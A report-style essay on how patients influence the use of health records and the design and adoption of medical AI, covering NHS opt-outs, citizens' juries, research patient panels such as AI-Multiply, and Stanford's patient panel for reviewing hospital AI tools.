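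Even if a company completely removed one patient's data and retrained its model, the predictions would seldom change much. If that patient is one of a million, the company can sell almost the same model on the same terms. Withdrawal can protect the patient's privacy, but it gives them very little influence over the project. Patients have had more influence when many of them refused at the same time.

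### How refusal stopped two national programmes

In 2013, NHS England announced care.data, a plan to copy coded information from every GP practice into a national database and link it to hospital records for researchers and planners to use. Patients could opt out, but the publicity was poor, and critics objected that companies might get access to the data. NHS England postponed the programme in February 2014. In July 2016, the government closed it and published a review by the National Data Guardian that proposed a new opt-out.

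According to medConfidential's *Opt out rates over time* (2026), official figures for 2016 showed that about 1.46 million patients (2.6%) had registered the GP opt-out and 1.23 million (2.2%) the forerunner of the national opt-out. These were too few to make the database useless. The opt-outs mattered mainly because they showed politicians that the programme had lost public trust, at a time when many doctors were also objecting.

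In the year care.data closed, researchers in Manchester asked two citizens' juries of 17 people each about a very similar scheme (Tully, Bozentko and colleagues, 2018, *Investigating the Extent to Which Patients Should Control Access to Patient Records*). They asked jurors to imagine an NHS body that linked GP and hospital records for research, and told them there was a small risk of being identified. Each jury met for three days and heard from five witnesses, including medConfidential's coordinator, who argued for more patient control, and a researcher who argued for wider use.

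By the end, 33 of the 34 supported using the records. Of these, 24 wanted patients to be able to opt out, six wanted to include only people who opted in, and three would have offered no choice. The opt-in supporters made the good argument that organisations would have to explain themselves properly if they needed people to sign up. Those who preferred an opt-out thought it would produce more complete data and cost less. One suggested that few people would opt out, but that many would be angry if they had no choice.

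Over the three days, 17 jurors became more willing to share data widely and two moved towards more patient control. The number who would give access to a drug company looking into a new treatment rose from 12 to 22, while only four would allow an insurer to use the records to set premiums. The sponsors were research institutes with an interest in wider access, but they had no control over the jury process or its results, and an independent panel reviewed the design. A few jurors still thought the witnesses were biased.

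Most informed people might therefore have accepted a scheme in which patients were told what was being done and could easily opt out. In 2021 NHS Digital tried again to collect GP records from the whole country, in a programme called General Practice Data for Planning and Research. Patients could opt out, but many patients and doctors thought NHS Digital had done too little to inform people.

GPs also resisted the scheme. *GP data scheme may face further delay* (Armstrong, 2021) describes a letter in which doctors in Tower Hamlets said they would refuse to hand over their patients' data. The signatories, who included local committees representing 113 practices, urged NHS Digital to write to every patient and asked for a legal right to opt out. A legal challenge had already delayed the programme, and NHS Digital then withdrew the notice that required practices to supply the data.

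The share of patients with a national opt-out more than doubled in 2021, to about 5.4%. The share with a GP opt-out, which would have kept their records in the practice, rose much less, from 2.6% to 3.3%. medConfidential blames the NHS for publicising only the national opt-out. Many people who objected to the collection of their GP records had therefore registered the opt-out that did less to prevent it.

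The protesters won several concessions. In July 2021 the government dropped the start date and said collection would not begin until patients could have their uploaded data deleted, the NHS had cleared its backlog of opt-outs, and a secure environment was ready for researchers. The promise of deletion was valuable, but it did not cover models trained on the data.

Another result was a new panel of lay members and organisations such as Cancer Research UK. According to NHS England's *Health and social care data public panel*, the panel began in summer 2021 to support the GP data programme. In September 2023 it expanded its remit to other data projects, including the Federated Data Platform, which connects data held by NHS organisations. It helps to write public information and plan engagement. NHS England says the panel's findings inform decisions, but its description mentions no power to delay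 or block a programme.

These two cases are better evidence of public influence than anything the citizens' juries achieved. The government stopped one national programme, postponed the other indefinitely, and made specific promises in response to objections. But patients had help from GPs, who controlled the records and could refuse to cooperate, and from campaigners, who had lawyers. Ministers were also worried about bad publicity. A small group of patients without those allies would have found it much harder to win these changes.

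Refusal is also a crude way to influence policy. It can stop a programme but does not show what people would accept instead, and it delayed research that most of the Manchester jurors would have supported.

### An AI project with an opt-out

The ABSTRACT study in Devon and Cornwall is an example of research where patients were asked about the opt-out first. The researchers planned to train models to predict a person's risk of stroke up to ten years ahead, using the scans, test results and medical histories of 118,736 people without asking each of them for consent. NHS staff would remove anyone with a national opt-out before de-identifying the data and passing it to the research team.

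*Opinions of the UK general public and stroke survivors* (Heseltine-Carp, Thurtson and colleagues, 2025) reports views on this plan from two focus groups with 16 people, interviews with 14 people in hospital and 61 survey responses. The paper gives the total as 83, but these numbers add up to 91. Everyone in the focus groups and interviews accepted the use of the data and thought there was enough opportunity to opt out. In the survey, 60 of 61 people considered it an appropriate use of NHS data.

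Participants' support depended on the data being secure and the research having a medical purpose, and some objected to sharing the data with insurance, technology or drug companies. The researchers assured the focus groups that they would not share it with commercial organisations. Later, the study's new oversight group of three people affected by stroke and three members of the public thought sharing anonymised data with some companies would be appropriate if it benefited patients. If the researchers act on that view, they will need to go back to the people who agreed on different terms.

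The participants' suggestions led to two documented changes. The researchers put up posters in supermarkets, GP surgeries and post offices to reach people who do not use social media. They also created a register, suggested by two focus group members, for people who had opted out nationally but wanted to join this project. Both changes gave people more control over their data but did not affect how the model worked.

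The near-unanimous support is weaker evidence of what the public as a whole thinks. Most participants had experienced stroke themselves or through someone close to them, which gave them a strong reason to want better prediction. Doctors with experience in stroke care ran the focus groups and interviews, and the interviews lasted less than ten minutes on average. The researchers also needed evidence of public support to get permission to use the data without consent. They acknowledge that they learned little about why people might object.

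*Exploring Consent to Use Real-World Data in Lung Cancer Radiotherapy* describes a two-day jury of patients, carers and members of the public that chose an "informed opt-out" for anonymised cancer data in 2022. People who have had time to consider the question seem fairly comfortable with opt-outs, provided they hear about the project and can find the form.

### The Single Patient Record and the Palantir opt-outs

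The government plans to combine each person's health and social care information in a Single Patient Record. The Health Bill, which would provide the legal powers, was still before Parliament on 1 December 2026. That day, PoliticsHome's *The single patient record must have trust built into it* (2026) called for the Bill to include patient rights. From 2028, patients should be able to see a core set of their data in the NHS App and request corrections. If the system works, a correction could reach every clinician who treats the patient, and perhaps later research extracts.

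The government's fact sheet, *Health Bill* (2026), presents the record as a tool for direct care. It says the bill creates no new legal route for research but leaves the existing ones in place, so researchers could still apply for the data. Understanding Patient Data lists AI development among the possible uses, and the planned Health Data Research Service may offer researchers de-identified information from the record. The government is reviewing the national opt-out, and until the review ends, patients cannot know which of these uses they will be able to refuse.

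In May 2026, ministers had not decided whether patients could opt out of the record for their own care. medConfidential's *Health Bill* (2026) proposes an amendment that would put the national opt-out into law and apply it to every use of the record except those that regulations exempt, mainly direct care. This would make the opt-out harder to weaken, though ministers could still widen the exemptions. Members of the Data Strategy Advisory Panel suggested a narrower protection, a ban on using the record for marketing or insurance.

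The Data Transformation Check and Challenge Group, which includes patient representatives, charities, the BMA and the ICO, examines these plans for NHS England. At its June meeting, recorded in NHS England's *Data Transformation Check and Challenge Group* (2026), members discussed how to tell the public that opting out does not remove their data from the Federated Data Platform. NHS England says the platform uses data either for direct care or in anonymised form, and the national opt-out covers neither. Members noted that even well-informed people may struggle to understand this.

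The misunderstanding matters because many people distrust Palantir, the American company that supplies the platform. The Next Web's *Health minister says mistrust of Palantir is pushing NHS patients* reports that national opt-outs rose by about 60,000 in four months, according to a letter from the health innovation minister, James Frith, dated 21 August 2026. In Understanding Patient Data's *About the UK Patient Data Sentiment Tracker* (2026), 41% of people asked about news stories on Palantir said the stories made them more likely to opt out or stay opted out. People who opt out for this reason leave their records on Palantir's platform but remove them from research projects that may have nothing to do with the company.

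The opt-outs may still have had a political effect. Frith told MPs that mistrust of Palantir was a concern and that the government's health plan might fail if patients stopped sharing data. The increase in opt-outs was only about 0.1% of the population, so ministers seem to have reacted to what it might lead to. A committee of MPs had already called on the government to drop the platform in 2027, when the contract allows it, and the opt-outs gave ministers another reason to consider doing so.

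The Check and Challenge Group has had some effect on what the public can read. After members raised an error in a privacy assessment, NHS England published more detail about which staff and suppliers can access the platform. The group spent less time on AI. An item about monitoring AI tools, based on a simulated system with made-up data, came last on the June agenda. Members agreed to move it up the agenda at their next meeting so they could discuss it properly.

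### The European opt-out

The European Union's regulation on the European Health Data Space, which came into force in 2025, will let people opt out of the reuse of their health data. Permitted reuse includes training AI. People will not have to give a reason for opting out, and they can change their minds later. Most of the rules on reuse are due to apply from March 2029. *A Nordic Perspective on Patient Online Record Access*, which discusses the original proposal, also describes a requirement that countries let people request corrections online.

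This is a stronger guarantee than patients in England have, but it has similar gaps. Countries can override the opt-out for certain public purposes, and it applies only where a person's data can be identified in a dataset. Opting out also does not affect permits already issued. Someone who hears about an AI project after its approval could therefore keep their records out of later projects but not that one.

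### Individual choice and collective decisions

Researchers often warn that opt-outs will bias their data. The bias depends less on how many people opt out than on who they are. In an invented example, a dataset covers 100,000 patients, 10,000 of them from one ethnic group. If 20% of that group opts out and 3% of everyone else does, the group's share falls from 10% to 8.4%. A developer can correct for the smaller share by giving the group's remaining records more weight. But if the members who opted out were also sicker than those who stayed, the model will underestimate illness in the group even after this correction.

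medConfidential argues that this harm is mostly hypothetical. In March 2025, 5.6% of patients had a national opt-out and 3.3% a GP opt-out, and the national rate was roughly the same in rich and poor areas. The group also points out that the pandemic dataset excluded people with a GP opt-out and was still useful. This is reasonable evidence that opt-outs have not ruined national research. It does not show that rates are even across ethnic groups or illnesses, however, and medConfidential itself reports that fewer than ten practices account for a tenth of all GP opt-outs. A model trained on data from one of those areas could have a serious gap.

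Low opt-out rates are also poor evidence of consent. In polls, about 20% of people believe they have already opted out, several times the true figure. According to medConfidential, almost half say they would opt out when given a neutral description of the current rules. People often don't do what they tell pollsters they would, but that doesn't mean the 94% without a national opt-out have all chosen to take part.

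Opt-outs also do not let patients set conditions, and better publicity would not change that. A woman who is happy for university researchers to train a model on her mammograms, but not for a company to own it, has to allow both or refuse both. A data access committee can approve the research and set conditions on ownership for everyone in the dataset, including people who have never heard of the project.

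But a committee cannot decide for a particular patient that a risk to their privacy is acceptable. Somebody with a stigmatised illness may have good reasons to refuse a project that every lay member supports. Opt-outs protect such patients, while collective decisions are better suited to setting the terms for everyone else. When patients use opt-outs to settle those terms too, as they did in 2014 and 2021, they damage research that few of them oppose.

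Understanding Patient Data raises the possibility of a "public veto" over future uses of the Single Patient Record that go beyond what people find acceptable. A veto would let the public reject a particular use, such as training a commercial model, without withdrawing their records from all other research. In May 2026 ministers had not decided whether to introduce one.

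## Do patient panels change how medical AI is designed and trained?

Opt-outs and vetoes affect which records researchers can use, but not what they build with them. To influence what researchers build, patients have to work with the people who design and train the model, usually on a panel attached to a research project. Such panels have changed what data a few projects use and how they test their models. There is much less evidence that patients have changed what a model predicts, which is often what patients care about most.

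### The choices a panel could affect

Suppose researchers plan to use health records to help people who live with several illnesses and take many medicines. They face at least five choices on which patients could reasonably have a view:

1. The problem to solve. The model could look for people who need urgent care, or for people who could safely stop taking one of their medicines.
2. The outcome to predict. Hospital admissions are easy to count, but patients may care more about staying independent.
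3. The data to include. Smoking, damp housing and the need for an interpreter could all affect someone's health or care.
4. The groups to test separately. These could include ethnic groups and people from poor neighbourhoods.
5. The balance between missed cases and false alarms.

The researchers can change some of these choices more easily than others. Once they have trained a model to predict admissions, they can change its alert threshold in minutes, but they would need different data and more training to make it predict patients' independence.

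The threshold still matters a lot. In an invented example, a model estimates each of 1,000 patients' risk of an emergency admission in the next year. A nurse invites everyone whose risk is above the threshold for tests and a review of their medicines.

| Estimated risk | Patients | Admitted within a year | Not admitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| 15% | 200 | 30 | 170 |
| About 3% | 700 | 20 | 680 |

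With the threshold at 30%, the nurse sees only the first group, which results in 50 false alarms and 50 missed cases. If the clinic lowers the threshold to 10%, the nurse also sees the second group, so missed cases fall to 20 but false alarms rise to 220. For each extra case found, there are between five and six extra false alarms (170 divided by 30). The change is worthwhile only if missing a case is at least that many times as bad as a false alarm.

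The same reasoning applies to any threshold, as long as the model's estimates are accurate. An alert for a patient with risk *p* finds a real case with probability *p* and is a false alarm with probability 1 − *p*. It is worth raising if a missed case is more than (1 − *p*)/*p* times as bad as a false alarm. A threshold of 30% therefore implies that a missed case is about 2.3 times as bad, and a threshold of 10% implies nine times as bad. A developer who leaves the threshold at 50% has treated the two errors as equally bad, perhaps without realising it.

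As with breast screening, the records cannot show which ratio is right. For someone who already attends three clinics, a false alarm means another journey, more blood tests and possibly another drug, while a missed case could mean weeks in hospital. Patients know what these are like, so they have a legitimate view on how to weigh them.

Researchers seldom give a panel the information it would need to discuss the consequences of a model's errors. Smiley, Villarreal-Zegarra and colleagues (2025), in *Methodological and reporting quality of machine learning studies on cancer diagnosis*, examined 45 recent studies that used machine learning to diagnose cancer, choose treatment or predict its course. Of these studies, 93% did not report or discuss the cost or consequences of errors.

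### Early attempts to involve patients

Until recently, few AI researchers worked with patients. *Ensuring patient and public involvement in the transition to AI‐assisted mental health* (Zidaru, Morrow and Stockley, 2021) reviewed 144 articles on AI and related technology in mental health care and found only five that pursued patient involvement. Many of the others described surveys, interviews or product tests, in which patients supplied information but did not advise on the work.

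For *Centering Public Perceptions on Translating AI Into Clinical Practice* (2023), Lammons, Silkens and colleagues consulted 17 public collaborators from research networks across England. The collaborators hoped that AI would shorten waiting times and reduce human error, but worried that private companies would sell patients' data. They also thought that involving the public would make AI work better. Two of them helped to analyse the transcripts and became co-authors. But the consultation was about medical AI in general, so the collaborators had no particular model to change.

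### AI-Multiply

AI-Multiply, an NIHR-funded project at Newcastle University and Queen Mary University of London, uses AI and health records to study how people come to have several long-term conditions and take many medicines. Its researchers consulted 42 people while preparing the project and then set up two groups of public contributors, one in Newcastle and one in London.

*Public and Patient Involvement in Artificial Intelligence and Big Data Healthcare Research* (Thompson, Bartle and colleagues, 2025) evaluated the work of the Newcastle group, which started with 30 people from across the UK. Contributors attended steering and full-team meetings, and each of the project's five strands held at least one session with them. They also joined the data engineering meetings, where researchers discuss how to prepare the records for a model.

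Some researchers feared that members of the public would disrupt these technical meetings. The involvement lead chose two experienced contributors, one who knew about AI and one who knew about data, who took turns attending and kept each other informed. Thompson and colleagues call this arrangement sustainable and effective. Reynolds, Mountain and colleagues (2025) studied the same project in *Targeting everyday decision makers in research* and recorded a less favourable account from one of the two. The meetings usually had no agenda in advance, so the contributors could not tell which ones were important, and patients had only an intermittent say.

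The most serious disagreement was about what to predict. Contributors suggested quality of life, independence and periods of wellness, and were uneasy about predicting death. The researchers were more interested in death and hospital readmission, which they could find in their two main sources, UK Biobank and a large database of GP records. They could not find wellness or quality of life there, and Reynolds and colleagues report that one session reached an impasse over this.

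Other suggestions failed for the same reason. Contributors wanted the project to link records from dentists, pharmacists and specialists, and were surprised to learn how fragmented the data was. In another strand, researchers used existing records to imitate clinical trials by comparing patients who had happened to receive different treatments. Contributors asked them to measure fatigue and independence, but the records mostly contained information such as prescriptions and readmissions. The team eventually introduced a "traffic light" system to show which ideas the data could support. This was more honest than collecting suggestions and ignoring them, but it did not make the missing data easier to get.

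The London group had a very different membership and ran into the same problem. *Using Arts‐Based Methods to Involve People Living in Tower Hamlets* (Remfry, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) describes six workshops with 22 people a local charity had invited. None had taken part in research involvement before, and only three spoke English as their first language. With help from an interpreter, they made collages and clay models about their health and tried out an AI image generator. When one participant asked for a picture in the style of a famous Bangladeshi artist, the software failed to produce it, which helped start a discussion of bias.

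Like the Newcastle group, the London group wanted AI to predict periods of health. The two groups were so different that their shared request probably reflects more than the tastes of a few volunteers. The researchers could try to infer health from a gap in the record, such as a year with no admissions or new prescriptions, but a gap may also mean that the patient couldn't see a doctor. Members of the London group had described struggling to get GP appointments.

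The Londoners also asked the researchers to take account of poor housing, which health records do not usually include. Remfry and colleagues suggest that future research could link records to local housing data. That would be difficult to arrange mid-project, because researchers have to apply for data before they start and approval can take years. A panel that first meets after the application is submitted may therefore be too late to affect the choice of data, even if the researchers agree with it.

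### Talking to the people who write the code

The Newcastle contributors had more success with decisions that researchers were still making. At a meeting about a third of the way through the project, a doctoral student pointed out that junior researchers constantly made small choices about which type of model to use or how to interpret a result. Senior staff might never hear about these choices. The contributors who helped run the group decided to meet the junior researchers without their managers.

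These sessions began in May 2024 and took place online twice a month. They lasted an hour, with an average of 19 contributors. The researchers presented unfinished work and asked for advice. Some were reluctant to sign up at first, and the organisers had to email them individually and get help from the project's leaders.

Reynolds and colleagues describe three changes that followed the first eleven presentations. One researcher added lifestyle factors, particularly smoking and heavy drinking, to an analysis. Another, who was adapting language models to predict patients' health, began comparing the models with existing risk scores after a contributor asked what advantage the models had. A third revised an analysis of chronic kidney disease after contributors discussed how disease differs from the kidneys' normal decline with age.

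The patient's question about risk scores was particularly good because a new model is of little use if a simple score that doctors already have works just as well. Smiley and colleagues found that only 51% of the cancer studies reported whether the researchers had considered existing performance benchmarks. A statistician could also have asked the question.

Not all the sessions worked so well. One clinician wanted to use AI to choose drugs for psoriasis, a skin disease. The clinician spent more than 40 minutes answering questions, mostly about the disease, and never got to discuss the planned research. The session led to no immediate change in methods. Some contributors valued the chance to learn about psoriasis, while others felt sidelined. The organisers then limited sessions to ten contributors, which made discussion easier but meant turning some people away or asking researchers to present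 twice.

The sessions also started too late to influence some important decisions. They began nearly halfway through the project's funding, after researchers had already settled many of the outcomes their models would predict. When a contributor asked the researcher working with the language models how the project defined having multiple conditions, the researcher said the clinicians had supplied the definition. The researchers in the sessions made the everyday choices but not all of the important ones.

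### Which cancer notes to include

Patients can change which data researchers use much more easily when the researchers already have access to the data the patients want. This was the case in a Manchester project that applied natural language processing, software that extracts information from written text, to cancer patients' notes. The researchers hoped to learn more about patients who are under-represented in clinical trials. *Data, dialogue, and design* (Oyewusi, Vasquez Osorio and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-hour event at which nine cancer survivors and carers discussed the plans with four researchers.

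The researchers had considered using only notes at least two years old, to reduce the risk that someone would recognise a patient still attending a clinic. The contributors thought this would exclude people and might bias the results. They were willing to accept a greater privacy risk if they thought the research was important. In response, the researchers widened the range of dates.

This is one of the clearest examples of patients changing the data behind medical AI, because Oyewusi and colleagues record the original idea, the objection and the new decision. The objection was also sound, because without recent notes the researchers would have learned little about the newest treatments.

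However, the contributors were accepting a risk on behalf of patients who were not present. The researchers had warned that a rare diagnosis or even a distinctive writing style could still identify someone. The nine contributors had volunteered an afternoon to help researchers, so they may trust researchers more than most patients do. The 18 members of the earlier British jury on free text were more cautious, although they considered patients' notes in general rather than a particular cancer project.

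The contributors also voted on consent. Six preferred to rely on the national opt-out, and three wanted a separate opt-out for this project. The researchers followed the majority, but the national opt-out was already the NHS's standard arrangement, so the vote is weaker evidence of influence than the change of dates. Contributors also asked for simple explanations that would reach people who don't speak English or use computers much, and they helped design a poster.

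### How many studies involve patients?

These projects are unusual. TRIPOD+AI, a checklist for reporting studies of prediction models, asks researchers to describe any patient and public involvement or to state that there was none. Smiley and colleagues found no report of involvement in the 45 cancer studies they reviewed. *A Scoping Review of the Photographic Assessment of Donor Liver Steatosis*, on AI that assesses livers for transplant, found none in six studies. *Performance of large language models for extracting clinical data from breast cancer*, a review of software that reads pathology reports, found that eight of nine studies did not mention it. At most one of these roughly 60 studies mentioned involvement.

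The true rate is probably higher, because researchers sometimes work with patients but leave it out of a technical paper, particularly if the journal has a strict word limit. Most of the liver studies also came out before the checklist. Smiley and colleagues picked the most recent papers they could find, 60% of them from China, so their results may not apply to countries such as the UK, where funders expect involvement. But if patients had made an important difference to many of these models, more of the researchers would probably have mentioned it.

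*Co-research in the development of AI and digital health tools for cancer* (Dantas, Reigada and colleagues, 2026) reviews when patients were involved in 40 studies of digital tools for cancer care. Of these, 32 (80%) involved patients in design and early development and 10 (25%) in putting the tool into use, with some doing both. None involved them in governance or monitoring afterwards. Only two of the 40 explicitly used AI or similar data-driven methods, and most of the rest were about apps, websites and remote consultations.

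There are practical reasons to involve patients mainly in the early stages. *The Patient/Industry Trade-off in Medical Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that researchers can apply methods from non-AI studies most directly before development begins. Many of the studies of public views reviewed in *Facilitating public involvement in research about healthcare AI* reported participants' lack of knowledge about AI as a limitation, but a patient can discuss what a tool is for without knowing how to train a model.

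Dantas and colleagues argue that this only partly explains the gap, because AI developers also keep decisions about data and testing closed to people without technical training. AI-Multiply gives their argument some support, since the question about risk scores required no programming. But the organisers had run introductory workshops and picked two contributors with relevant knowledge for the most technical meetings. Most projects would need to do something similar before patients could contribute much at that level.

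### What patients have changed

Projects report four types of effect. None of the reviews counts effects by type, so the last column is a rough judgement based on the projects' own accounts. Remfry and colleagues cite two further examples from earlier work. After involving patients, a project on severe mental illness turned towards AI whose results can be explained. Patients also influenced the moral trade-offs in the redesign of a flawed kidney transplant algorithm.

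| What changed | Examples | How often projects document it |
|---|---|---|
| Communication | Simpler explanations and a poster in Manchester; researchers' presentation skills in AI-Multiply | Often |
| Research questions | The mental health project's turn towards explainable AI; the London group's list of priorities | Suggestions are common, but adopted ones are much rarer |
| Data | More recent cancer notes in Manchester; smoking and drinking in AI-Multiply | Occasionally |
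| The model or its testing | Comparison with risk scores and the revised kidney analysis in AI-Multiply; trade-offs in the transplant algorithm | Rarely |

Changes to communication are probably the most common because they take little effort and rarely conflict with the researchers' other goals. They can still be valuable, because patients who understand what a model does are better able to object to it.

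Many of the changes to research questions are still plans. The London group produced more than 20 questions and topics, including why some people develop several conditions when young. Remfry and colleagues say the project will use some of them, and that others are beyond its scope or data.

Changes to the model itself are the hardest to find. Reynolds and colleagues write that the sessions with junior researchers changed the features and outcomes of AI models. Most of their specific examples concern inputs and testing, though the outcome in the kidney analysis may also have changed. Neither the AI-Multiply papers nor the Manchester paper describes contributors changing an alert threshold.

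Clinicians seem to have more influence, but even they do not often decide what goes into a model. *Participatory Design of AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Rambach, Gleim and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 studies in which clinical staff helped develop or test AI to support their decisions. Staff helped identify the variables for training the model in six of the studies, and helped develop the displays and explanations in about 20. Patients took part in only a few, and researchers rarely discussed fairness or bias explicitly with participants. Part of the difficulty in influencing a model therefore affects everyone outside the technical team, including doctors whose support the developers need.

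### How good is the evidence?

Most of this evidence comes from people who worked on the projects. Members of AI-Multiply wrote all three papers about it, and the researchers who ran the Manchester event also analysed the results, using their own notes and the contributors' sticky notes. Insiders know things that an outside evaluator could easily miss, such as why somebody added a variable, but they also have a reason to present involvement as a success, since funders increasingly require it. Reynolds and colleagues do, however, describe the less successful psoriasis session in as much detail as the other one.

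Eight of the 11 researchers who presented to the Newcastle group said the session would "definitely" influence their work, and the other three thought this possible. The organisers sent the survey within a day of each session, so most of the answers were about intentions rather than changes already made. Only 31 contributor surveys came back from sessions that averaged 19 contributors each, a response rate of roughly one in seven. Contributors who had a bad time or said nothing may have been less likely to reply.

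Thompson and colleagues had similar difficulties. Some of their surveys had only eight responses, and they collected few views from the researchers themselves. Most of the Newcastle contributors who took part in the evaluation already had experience of research involvement.

A more basic problem is that none of the projects had a comparison, so nobody knows what the same researchers would have built without a panel. The language model project might have added the risk scores later anyway, when a supervisor or journal reviewer asked for them. Reynolds and colleagues also don't report whether including smoking and drinking made the predictions more accurate.

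Researchers could easily test that last point by training the model with and without the new variables and comparing the results. They could also write down their plans before meeting a panel, so that any later change would be visible. AI-Multiply did something close to this, with researchers setting out what they wanted from a session and staff following up afterwards to log what they had done. The team had hoped to use a more thorough method of planning and assessment but simplified it because researchers lacked time and found it a burden.

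Comparing accuracy would miss some of the most important effects, though. Predicting periods of wellness is a different task from predicting death, and whether it is more useful depends partly on what patients want.

### Influence through discussion

Defenders of panels can reply that much of what contributors do doesn't appear in a log of changes. Researchers make hundreds of small decisions while building a model, and a conversation with patients can affect many of these decisions without anyone noticing. Remfry and colleagues describe some of the influence on algorithms as "harder to quantify". The clinician studying psoriasis changed no methods after the session but reported being more aware of factors that could matter in later analyses. Another researcher said the group had prompted new ideas about using machine learning tools.

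This is plausible, and a panel may have achieved something even if nobody can point to a line of code it changed. Senior colleagues influence junior ones in the same way, and few people ask for proof of that. But the same argument could be made for a panel whose advice researchers soon forgot. If the influence is substantial, some of it should show up in what researchers later do, as it did with the risk scores.

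It would also help if contributors could see the results of their input. One told Thompson and colleagues that the researchers seemed willing to listen, but was unsure whether they had acted on anything. Another asked the researchers to say which suggestions they had not used and why, so that contributors could learn from the answers.

The London workshops will eventually provide a partial test. Contributors worried about whether AI would be fair to ethnic minorities, and Remfry and colleagues plan to check their models' performance separately by ethnic group, sex and deprivation. When the models come out, anyone will be able to see whether the researchers did this, but it will be harder to know whether they would have done it without the workshops.

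## Can patients help a hospital decide which AI tools to use?

A hospital that buys a finished AI tool has little influence over how the developer trained it, but it can refuse the tool, limit who uses it, adjust its alerts and decide what staff tell patients. A panel of patients advises on these choices at Stanford Health Care, a California hospital group that treats more than a million people a year.

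### From request to decision

Hospitals organise their reviews differently, but most need to answer the same questions.

| Stage | What the hospital needs to know | What patients could add |
|---|---|---|
| Request | What problem would the tool solve? | Whether patients think it is a problem |
| Technical review | Does it work on this hospital's patients? | Which errors would do the most harm |
| Financial review | Are the benefits worth the cost? | Whether the promised benefits to patients are real |
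| Ethical review | Who could lose out, and what should staff tell patients? | Their own concerns and preferences |
| Decision | Should the hospital adopt, change or refuse the tool? | A vote, if the committee has a seat for them |

The technical review should use the hospital's own records, because the same tool can produce many more false alerts per correct alert in one hospital than in another. Suppose, with invented numbers, that software for detecting sepsis (a dangerous reaction to infection) catches 80% of cases and wrongly flags 10% of patients who do not have it. If 100 of 1,000 patients have sepsis, the software raises 80 correct alerts and 90 false ones. If only 20 of 1,000 have it, the software raises 16 correct alerts and 98 false ones, or about six false alerts for every correct one. Staff may then start to ignore the alerts, which is known as alert fatigue. UW Health, a hospital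 system in Wisconsin, tests predictive tools on its own data and checks how often they raise an alert, according to *Governance of Clinical AI applications to facilitate safe and equitable deployment*.

The financial review covers more than money. Christopher Sharp, Stanford Health Care's chief medical information officer, distinguishes "hard" value, such as savings or shorter hospital stays, from "soft" value. In Healthcare Innovation's *Stanford Health Care Focuses on Fair, Useful, and Reliable AI Models* (2026), Sharp gives note-taking software as an example of soft value, saying that doctors who use it don't see more patients but do see them "better". Patients are well placed to judge whether their visits have improved.

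The ethical review covers questions such as consent, fairness and who is accountable for an automated decision. *Enabling Responsible, Secure and Sustainable Healthcare AI* (2025) recommends giving these questions to a committee that also screens proposals and can ask for regular accuracy reports after launch.

Hospitals can easily leave patients out of decisions about AI tools. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* describes a hospital that developed its rules for generative AI with medical leaders, lawyers, security staff and frontline clinicians. That list does not include patients, although the software worked with their records. The ethics committee classed the project as a practice study, so the hospital could start using the software without a formal trial protocol, and the medical directors authorised it.

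### How Stanford's patient panel works

Stanford calls its review a Fair, Useful and Reliable Model (FURM) assessment. A university lab called HEAL-AI handles the ethical part. Michelle Mello, a professor of law and health policy, and Danton Char, an anaesthetist who studies bioethics, direct the lab. The Patient-Centered Outcomes Research Institute, an American research funder, awarded them $1 million to develop the method, according to Stanford Health Policy's *Stanford Team Wins PCORI Funding Award to Build Ethical Assessment Process*.

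The Patient Partner Panel began in autumn 2024. Stanford Law School's *The Importance of Engaging Patients in Health Care AI Governance* says the team recruited 14 patients, while HEAL-AI's *Patient Partner Panel* lists 10, so the membership may have changed. The members came from the hospital's existing programme for patients and families and differ in health, disability, ethnicity, age and profession. Some had long careers in computer science, while others were new to AI. Stanford trained them in person in the basics of AI. It also pays them for their time and invites them to events where they can learn more.

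HEAL-AI's *Our Process* describes how the lab assesses a tool, which it aims to do within 30 days. The team first asks the people proposing the tool how it works and how staff would use it, then interviews eight to ten people, including developers, the clinicians who would use the tool, and patients.

Four panel members also discuss the tool on a video call. Beforehand, they receive a plain-English explanation of what it does, why its supporters want it, what is known about its performance, and how it might affect patients and staff. A moderator asks them to think aloud about what could go wrong and what they would prefer. The lab wants to know, for example, when patients would expect staff to ask for consent, and how they would balance false alarms against missed cases, which research panels seldom get to discuss.

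The law school describes these focus groups as monthly, but according to HEAL-AI, members take part every couple of months. Both could be right if four of ten members attend each month, since each member would then take part about every two and a half months.

The ethics team then analyses the transcripts and drafts a report with recommendations. Every panel member can suggest revisions, and a separate group of AI ethics experts checks that the report is complete. The final version goes to the people who proposed the tool and to the hospital's Data Science Executive Committee, which decides whether to go ahead.

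The panel therefore advises rather than decides, but it has a regular route to the people who do decide. *From Pilot Trap to Institutional Capacity*, a case study of a clinical AI project with no formal patient involvement, argues that such a route matters more than inclusion alone, because without it nobody has the job of acting on what patients say. HEAL-AI does not describe giving the panel a vote, or requiring the committee to tell panel members why it rejected their advice.

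### What difference has the panel made?

HEAL-AI's *Resources* includes three example ethics reports. One covers RadiRead, which helps radiologists write imaging reports, and another covers Copilot, which drafts notes from clinic visits. The third covers software that predicts whether the hospital could successfully appeal an insurer's refusal to pay, and drafts the appeal letter.

The insurance tool is a good choice for ethical review, even though it makes no medical decisions. If the hospital appealed only when the software predicted success, patients with unusual cases might have to pay the bill themselves. A patient on UW Health's committee, by contrast, would have no say on a model that predicts payment. The committee gives such a model as an example of a tool it does not oversee because it has no clear connection to clinical care.

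The main account of the panel's work is *Engaging Patients in AI Governance*, an April 2026 editorial in BMJ Digital Health & AI by Mello, Nag and colleagues. They conclude that involving patients is "feasible and valuable" despite the technical complexity. They write that people with long experience of care at the hospital can point out problems in how staff would use a tool. This is plausible because a patient may see several departments in one day, while a developer visits only one.

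There is less detail about what the hospital did in response. Stanford Health Policy's *STAT Features Stanford’s Ethical Assessment Lab for AI in Health Care* summarises a news article on the panel and says patients are reshaping decisions on alert fatigue, missed diagnoses and overnight blood draws. Somebody who has spent weeks on a ward knows what it is like to be woken for a blood test, which a data scientist might think of only as a source of data. But the summary does not name the tools involved or say what the hospital changed, so these examples need following up before they can be tied to specific changes. HEAL-AI also says it sometimes helps the hospital say no, but not whether patients' objections were the reason.

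As with AI-Multiply, the people arguing for the panel also run it or sit on it. Mello and Char direct the lab, and their two co-authors, Sudip Nag and Chiquita Tuttle, are panel members. Stanford Health Care helped fund the research. Including patients as authors is better than speaking for them, but an independent evaluator would still need to compare each proposal before and after the panel saw it, and ask the committee why it accepted or rejected each recommendation.

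### Patients at other hospitals

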